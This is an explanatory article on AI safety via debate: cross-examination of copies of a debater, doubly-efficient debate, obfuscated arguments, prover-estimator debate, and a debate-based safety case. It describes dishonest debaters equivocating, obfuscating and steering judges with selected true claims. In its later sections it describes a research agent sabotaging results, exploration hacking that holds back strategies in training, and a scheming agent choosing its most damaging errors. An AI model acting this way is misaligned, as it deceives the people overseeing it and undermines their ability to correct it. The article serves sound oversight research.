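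| Where the number 5 belongs | "Three primes between 0 and 5" | "Two primes between 5 and 10" | Do the counts add up to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower range only | True | False, only 7 | Yes |
| Upper range only | False, only 2 and 3 | True | Yes |
| Both ranges | True | True | No, 5 counts twice |

In a case this small, the critic can point out the double counting, but the physics debates were harder. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement doesn't, so no water spills. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

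Honest debaters tried to explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably in the available space. Judges also couldn't simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because the 250-character limit forced honest debaters to be ambiguous too.

### Questioning a copy that doesn't know what comes next

Cross-examination deals with this by asking what a debater meant at the time. Instead of making an argument, a debater can ask a question of up to 200 characters about an earlier statement. A copy of the statement's author, restored to the moment just after writing it, answers. The copy can't see the later debate or communicate with other copies. The questioner can then quote the exchange to the judge.

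In the prime example, the critic asks which range 5 belongs to. If the copies always put it in the lower range, the critic attacks the upper count, where the only remaining prime is 7. If they always put it in the upper range, the critic attacks the lower count. If they put it in both, the critic attacks the addition. If the copies disagree, the critic quotes the contradictory answers.

A debater who correctly counts three primes up to 5 and one more from 6 to 10 has no reason to vary its answer, because the same answer defends the argument whichever claim the critic plans to attack. A dishonest debater needs different answers for different attacks, but the copy being questioned doesn't know which attack is coming.

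Answering at random doesn't help a dishonest debater for long. If a copy gives one answer with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*, the chance that *k* copies all agree is

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each copy is equally likely to give either of two answers, ten copies all agree only 0.2% of the time. If each copy gives one particular answer 95% of the time, all ten agree 60% of the time, but the critic can then plan its attack around that answer.

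The same arithmetic can hurt an honest debater. If it misreads a question 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten copies contradicts the rest. The 2019 rules let the questioner choose which answers to show. Showing the judge all ten would make it easier to recognize the odd answer as a mistake. A commenter raised the related problem that even honest copies can answer a very obscure question differently.

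A debater can also refuse to give a clear answer. Barnes and colleagues hope the critic can quote the refusal to stop the debater from relying on the claim later, but they think some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still get around the rule.

Nobody can copy a person, so the 2019 experiments used a substitute. If an opponent's answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to the earlier round, the opponent settled on an answer, and they replayed the debate from there, which required good faith. The researchers also designed a version for teams of two, in which one teammate leaves the room and later answers in place of the earlier copy. The challenger's own teammate then guesses which answer came from the person who had left. The researchers hadn't tested this version, and a commenter pointed out that a team that expects to lose should always challenge, because a blind guess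 wins half the time.

Cross-examination is much easier with language models. A developer can query the same model again with the later messages removed from its context (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023).

But training models under this rule might be unstable. A dishonest debater wants its own copies to agree on an answer that its opponent, another copy of the same model, can't predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where a team loses unless both members make the same move. Teammates who choose at random often fail to match, but following a fixed plan makes them predictable. The researchers suspect that the debate game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle.

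### What separate copies add in theory

Cross-examination can test a solution that is too long for anyone to write down. In an invented example, a network has 2<sup>300</sup> transmitters, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a short program determines which are neighbours. Neighbours must use different frequencies, and only three are available. The proposer claims that the frequencies can be assigned this way.

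Asking the proposer directly about two neighbouring transmitters proves little, because it can pick two different frequencies on the spot. Two copies of the proposer can't coordinate their answers if each is asked about only one transmitter. When no working plan exists, any fixed plan gives some pair of neighbours the same frequency, and a critic who knows the plan can name that pair. If the copies make up their answers at random instead, they will contradict each other when the critic asks several of them about the same transmitter.

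Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends debate from problems in PSPACE to problems in NEXP. NEXP also includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, like the network plan.

Like the PSPACE theorem, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes told Filan that this is "a totally unreasonable assumption" for real models. No real critic could search 2<sup>300</sup> transmitters for the faulty pair. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can exploit such limits by breaking an easy problem into intractable ones.

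### Checking one step of a long computation

Doubly-efficient debate gives up some of this theoretical reach so that an honest debater needs only realistic computing power. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a question that a program, or a set of written instructions, can answer in *T* steps. An honest debater does work proportional to *T* log *T*, only a little more than answering the question directly, and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge does far less work than either debater, so the method is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge.

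With cross-examination, the proposer writes out every step of the computation. The critic repeats the computation and names one step that it says is wrong. The judge reads only that step and the earlier results it depends on. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so an honest critic can always name one. If every step is right, any step that a dishonest critic names will pass the judge's check.

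The written record serves the same purpose as the saved copies, because the proposer commits to every step before learning which one the critic will attack. Without cross-examination, the debaters have to find the error by repeatedly halving the sequence of steps, and the proposer has to state the complete contents of the program's memory at each midpoint. For a million steps, the judge has to read about 20 of these snapshots. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the few memory entries that the disputed step uses.

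Some steps may need human judgement. In the paper's example, a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn is meant to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The proposer leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of human raters would agree it has such a flaw. If the critic disputes the prediction, raters judge only that study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

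If the critic accepts the prediction, the debaters turn it into a yes or a no at random. A copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.75 give 0.37. This is below the predicted probability, which is also 0.75, so the answer at this step is yes. Neither debater can control the outcome, because each number comes from a copy that doesn't know the other number.

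The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be enormous. It depends on *K*, which measures how much small errors in the predictions can change the final answer. For a disputed step, the protocol collects

192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100

ratings. Even when *K* is 1, this comes to about 20 million, because the judge has to detect errors of about a sixth of a percentage point. The proof only needed a fixed number, not a small one, and a practical version would have to accept cruder checks. For some computations, *K* grows in proportion to *T*, and the savings disappear.

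The theorem also assumes that people could check the whole argument given enough time, and that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people consistently get some of the questions wrong.

### How little the judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how many bits of a debate the judge needs to inspect. Suppose a computation consists of *m* elementary operations, each of which combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the result of every operation, and the critic points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads at most

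log<sub>2</sub> *m* + 3

bits. The logarithm covers the critic's pointer, and the other three bits are the disputed result and its two inputs. A computation with a million operations requires 23 bits, and one with a trillion requires 43.

Harder problems need one more stage. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate, which may be long. The proposer then writes out each operation the judge would perform to evaluate that debate, and the critic points to one of them. The judge checks only that operation instead of carrying out the whole evaluation. The researchers use this method to show that a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that an efficient debate can decide.

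They put the figure at about 20 bits for a question a million bits long. That is also roughly the minimum if every bit of the question matters. The exact number depends on how long the judge's evaluation would take.

The judge reads less, but the debate becomes longer because the proposer has to write down every operation. The result also keeps the PSPACE theorem's assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge never errs. Deciding whether a study is flawed is very different from checking whether two bits combine correctly, and one systematic human mistake in that decision could decide the whole debate.

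### A correct verdict that still steers the judge

A debate can end in the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which it is. The debater also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance, so it favours evidence that points to that cause. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe but may come away with a false belief about who is responsible.

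Holland and colleagues analysed a simple version of this in doubly-efficient debate. At each step, the proposer has to report a probability. It moves every report slightly up if a certain hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false. Shifts below 1/(2400*K*) are too small for an honest critic to dispute, and they change the proposer's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. But the information that the record reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

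Δ²*T*,

where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* the number of steps, until the record has given the fact away.

When *K* is 1, the largest of these shifts is about 0.04 percentage points, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. In this form, the method conveys a single yes-or-no fact slowly. A debater writing in English could do it much faster, perhaps with one well-chosen detail about rust, but Holland and colleagues didn't test debates in ordinary language.

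They propose letting the critic also object to a steady drift. Random errors mostly cancel out over many steps but a constant shift doesn't, so a check covering 10,000 steps can detect shifts about a hundred times smaller than a check of a single step can. With this rule, an honest proposer defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and a proposer with a detectable shift wins less than 1% of the time. But the judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only steady drift. A proposer could move some reports up and others down in a pattern that leaves the average unchanged.

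Selective use of true claims differs from a convincing error because the verdict is correct. It matters when people act on more than the verdict, or when developers reuse the debate's transcript for another purpose. Cross-examination doesn't prevent it, because a debater that makes only true claims can answer every question consistently.

### What language-model experiments have tested

Most debate experiments with language models use neither cross-examination nor recursion. Under recursion, a critic who exposes a false step automatically wins, but Kenton and colleagues had their judge rule on the final answer, so exposing one didn't guarantee a win. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters couldn't abandon the statement they had to defend, but they could still change what they meant by its words.

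Two negative results don't count against cross-examination or recursion, because neither study tested these rules. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did no better when they could question the debaters between rounds. But those debaters knew everything said so far, whereas cross-examination works by questioning a copy of a debater that doesn't. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing to the critic's first message, but their rules didn't require later rounds to narrow the dispute, as recursion does.

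Jiang and colleagues tested the method most similar to recursion, a cooperative search for a crux, but their models nearly always ended up agreeing, so the judge rarely had to rule on a single disputed claim.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to break claims down recursively. They used a later variant in which the second player gives a probability for each smaller claim and the first player picks the claim whose probability looks most wrong. Both players started from a model with only one billion parameters and argued about QuALITY reading questions. A stronger model checked the final claim. Training didn't produce truthful reasoning. The players either exploited weaknesses in the probability estimates or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information.

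Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. That is hard to establish with models this small. Before training, the second player sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and the scoring program recorded these failures as perfect estimates. The first player also received at most 20 updates. The experiment shows that incentives that are sound in theory don't guarantee good training, but it provides little evidence about what stronger models would learn, and it didn't include cross-examination.

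The practical evidence for cross-examination itself is still mostly the worked examples from 2019. Barnes and colleagues called these promising but did not report how often judges reached the right verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' slides on doubly-efficient debate listed experiments with language models as future work. The February 2026 paper still lists as an open question whether real models would show the savings it predicts.

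Cross-examination would be fairly easy to add to an existing training run. The critic would write one question, a program would send it to the proposer with only the problem and the original solution as context, and the judge would see the answer. Researchers could then compare runs with and without the question, and check whether the critic learns to expose real contradictions or just to confuse an honest proposer.

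## What if no debater can locate the flaw?

When neither debater can locate the flaw in a false argument, the critic has to guess which claim to dispute, and the debate usually ends at a true one. Critics in earlier experiments often missed flaws they could have found, but here even a much better-trained critic might do no better. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. A later method, prover-estimator debate, in theory stops these arguments from winning, but it also rejects some true arguments.

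### A ball on a string

One of Barnes and Christiano's questions was about a ball attached to a pole by a string. In an invented, simplified version, the question is whether the ball speeds up as it circles the pole and winds the string around it, without friction or gravity. An expert knows that it doesn't, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion, which changes the ball's direction but not its speed.

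A dishonest debater says that the ball does speed up, and makes two claims:

1. After five turns, the string pulls at least three times as hard as it did at the start.
2. After five turns, more than a third of the string is still unwound.

At a constant speed, the pull triples only when the unwound string has shrunk to a third of its original length, so both claims could be true only if the ball sped up. Its speed is constant, so exactly one claim is false. The first is false if more than a third of the string is left, and the second is false otherwise. An expert who doesn't know how much string five turns use up can't tell which claim is false.

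Here the honest debater could measure the string, but a dishonest debater can keep splitting the claims. Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic. To defend a false conclusion *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that neither side can settle and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, whether or not *A* is true. The debater then splits each claim again using new uncertain statements, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and still only one is false.

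Another of their examples uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. A quick test proves that it isn't prime but doesn't find any factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They saw no such clue in the physics debates.

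### One false step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false, but neither side has any idea which. A critic who must name the false step succeeds 1% of the time. Recursion doesn't improve the odds. If the critic first picks one of ten groups of ten steps and then one step within it, the chance of success is 10% × 10%, or 1%. In the earlier dispute over the number of primes up to 100, by contrast, the critic could count the primes in each half, so it always knew which half to attack.

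Cross-examination doesn't help either. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is, so it can commit to every detail in advance and answer consistently.

A true argument of this length would win every debate and a false one would win 99% of them, so training would barely favour the truth. If the judge instead sided with any critic who said that some step must be wrong, every long argument would lose, because a critic can say this about a true argument too.

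The judge can't easily tell the two kinds apart by reading them. Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments were also long. Each had around 30 claims, even though they had written out less than half of the argument. Their debaters' largest disagreement over any basic claim was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a basic claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even 99% may not be enough, because if each of 100 independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%.

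An honest debater can't always offer a shorter argument, because experts often rely on concepts and instincts built up over many examples. An argument that a layperson can check step by step may be far longer than the expert's own reasoning.

The debaters could write out the whole argument and have a model check every step, but only if the argument is small compared with the available computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws. Prover-estimator debate is designed for the second kind of argument.

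### Replacing the critic with an estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced the method in 2025 in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover takes the proposer's role. The estimator replaces the critic but never has to name a flaw. In the current version, a debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small starting reward if a random draw using that probability matches its answer.
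2. The prover bets that the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into sub-claims that together decide it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A program works out what these new probabilities imply about the original claim and settles the bet.
5. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability it disputes, and the process repeats from step 2.
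6. At the last claim, a human judgement settles the final bet.

Let *p* be the estimator's earlier probability for a claim and *v* the probability that its new estimates imply. Let *s* be 1 if the prover bet that *p* was too low, −1 if it bet that *p* was too high and 0 if it bet that *p* was about right. The prover's average reward for the round is proportional to

*s*(*v* − *p*),

and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, *v* is the human verdict, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.

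In the 100-step example, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so the estimator gives it a probability of 0%. The prover divides the steps into ten groups. The estimator replies that exactly one group is flawed and that each group has a 90% chance of being sound. These estimates still imply 0% for the conclusion, so the prover can't gain from a bet.

The prover picks a group and splits it into ten steps. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the whole group a 90% chance, which matches its earlier estimate. The prover then picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. The human almost always finds that the step is true, so the prover gains 0.01 in 99% of cases, but it loses 0.99 in the other 1%, and its average gain is zero.

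The estimator therefore needs to express the right amount of doubt, not to find the flaw. The prover must be unable, on average, to tell the estimator's probabilities apart from the truth. To show that such an estimator exists, the proof starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever the prover could use a test to distinguish the estimates from the true answers, the proof adjusts the estimates to defeat that test. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left.

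Nobody can run this procedure in practice because it uses the true answers. The proof uses it to show that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find one. The bound on the estimator's size also grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim per round. With ten sub-claims, as in the example, the bound includes a factor of about a billion, so practical debates would probably have to split claims into only a few parts.

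### What stability requires

The method can reject a true argument if a small error in one sub-claim could overturn it. If all 100 steps are true and essential, a dishonest estimator can still give the conclusion 0% and each step 99% by claiming that exactly one step is wrong. An honest estimator would give the same estimates for the false argument. The honest prover can pick any step and win its bet, but gains only 0.01.

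The stability condition limits how much small errors in the sub-claims can affect the conclusion. A split is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong,

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ *ρε*.

This has to hold even if errors in different sub-claims tend to occur together. A smaller *ρ* means a more robust argument. The table compares three arguments, two of them about whether most of 99 papers show that a drug works.

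| Argument | Fewest errors that overturn it | Share of its supporting claims | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the drug | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the drug | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| A proof with 100 essential steps | 1 | 1% | 100 |

The first argument is stable for a *ρ* of 4. If all 66 supporting papers are sound, an estimator that gives the conclusion a 0% probability has to claim that at least 17 of them are wrong, so it must give some sound paper at least a 26% chance of being wrong. The honest prover can pick that paper and gain at least 0.26. The other two arguments are unstable unless the protocol allows a *ρ* of 50 or 100, which makes the rewards for honesty very small.

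The original definition used the probability of each sub-claim given the earlier ones, which caused an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 uses each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

No one knows how often real questions have stable arguments. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a blog post about the paper's original version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) argue that a stable argument exists when enough independent evidence supports each basic claim. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge could tell that it is independent. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so the revised paper suggests using a proof checker such as Lean to verify mathematical sub-claims and debate for the rest.

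### False claims lose, but some true claims lose too

One of the theorem's two guarantees is soundness, which means that false claims lose. Whatever strategy the prover adopts, it earns almost nothing on average from wrong answers against some estimator with comparable computing power. This holds even when the prover's arguments are unstable and nobody can solve the sub-claims.

Completeness means that true claims can win. An honest prover is sure of a minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every sub-claim and has a stable way to split the question. With *d* rounds of splitting, that minimum is

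1 / *ρ*<sup>*d* + 1</sup>.

With a *ρ* of 4 and three rounds, it is 1/256. The bets grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, so an honest prover that finally exposes the estimator's lie can recover everything it lost earlier.

Only completeness depends on stability. If a true answer has no stable argument, the prover can't reliably earn a reward for it. The developer then loses a useful answer but doesn't have to accept a false one.

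A developer could also use the prover's average reward to check whether training has worked, without an answer key. In theory, the reward reaches a known threshold only if the prover's answers are mostly correct. This check is reliable only if the estimator plays well, because the prover could also earn a high reward against a weak estimator.

Soundness also requires the two players to have similar knowledge. A commenter on the blog post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory treats the two players as the same model or similar ones. A much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

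### Should this change anyone's mind about the problem?

Replying to the blog post, Beth Barnes, who together with Christiano had described the problem, called the paper impressive technical work but said it should not be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down recursively. Barnes also thought the title was a bit misleading, because the paper doesn't show that debate can avoid the problem in general.

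Irving, a co-author of the paper, answered "I agree with this!" and said the team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. Irving thought earlier experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. The revised paper keeps the title but claims only to mitigate the problem.

Jacob Pfau, who was not an author of the paper, asked Barnes to explain the objection. Pfau suggested that the result should change the minds of most people who hadn't realized that obfuscation need only threaten completeness. Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. Barnes said the difficulty had always been telling honest complex arguments from dishonest ones, since anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

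Barnes's objection seems right about the original problem. In the 100-step example, the new rules make the false argument lose but don't let the true one win. They are still better than rejecting every long argument, because they can accept stable ones.

Barnes sees two ways the problem might still be manageable. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. Alternatively, a new protocol might detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. That would let a judge trust some unstable arguments, such as a proof built from mathematical concepts that both debaters have mastered.

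### A simpler protocol, and a limit on all of them

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. The proposer splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The critic can win immediately by showing that the split is too sensitive to errors, meaning its *ρ* is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. A human judges the final sub-claim.

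The critic doesn't have to estimate how likely any claim is to be true. If the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support the drug but most don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be wrong, so a claim picked at random has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If the proposer says that exactly 50 papers support the drug, the critic can object that one mistake would reverse the result.

Over *d* rounds, the critic catches a false answer with probability at least

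1 / *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>.

With a *ρ* of 4 and three rounds, a single debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false answer, so 293 debates are enough to catch one at least 99% of the time. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, checking the whole tree would mean judging 970,299 basic claims.

This guarantee covers every individual question, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average across many. Honesty is also each player's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, which makes training harder.

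Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, each basic claim needs a separate human judgement, and nobody can inspect how people reach those judgements. The critic and judge together must then check at least 0.98*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> basic claims to be right 99% of the time. For the 100-step argument, two rounds of ten-way splits give a *ρ* of 10 and a *d* of 2, so the critic and judge must check at least 98 of the 100 steps.

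This result strengthens Barnes's objection because it extends the loss of unstable true arguments from one protocol to any method that treats human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could avoid this loss by relaxing that assumption or by making better use of what the critic knows.

No experiment has yet tested whether these methods stop obfuscation. Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate but didn't plant any hidden flaws. The estimator's accuracy still fluctuated heavily when they used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters instead of the one-billion-parameter model described earlier. In one debate after training, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

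### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre.

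The sketch makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The second claim depends on solving the obfuscated arguments problem. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, too long to carry out, that explores every argument and counterargument and has people judge every branch. Debate is meant to reach nearly the same answers by following a single branch. If obfuscated arguments can win, debate may accept an answer that the full process would reject.

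Repeating the debate would not fix this. In the sketch, the developers debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 1% chance of finding a hidden flaw, ten debates would have less than a 10% chance of finding it.

The second claim also needs stability, meaning that small errors don't change the conclusion, because debate can only approximate the full process. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to support this assumption, so they left the space for evidence blank. They expect unstable questions to go unanswered, which is safe but makes the agent less useful. Much of the agent's work would be in AI research, and nobody has measured how many of its questions have stable arguments.

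Human judgements must also be free of serious systematic errors, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts to establish. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a prover might still win by using the same word in different senses across sub-claims. In their work on steering, Holland and colleagues add that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose true claims that mislead the judge about something else. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debates about whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss this kind of bias.

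The first claim depends on the agent trying its best during training. An agent might deliberately avoid certain winning strategies, such as counterarguments it is hiding from people, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking. One proposed test is to keep training the estimator while the prover stays fixed. If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, the prover probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to reliably rule out exploration hacking.

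The fourth claim limits the argument to settings that can tolerate a few errors, even the most harmful ones. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time would make about ten errors in 1,000 decisions, and a scheming agent could choose the ten that do the most damage. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. If one error could be catastrophic, retraining the agent afterwards would be too late.
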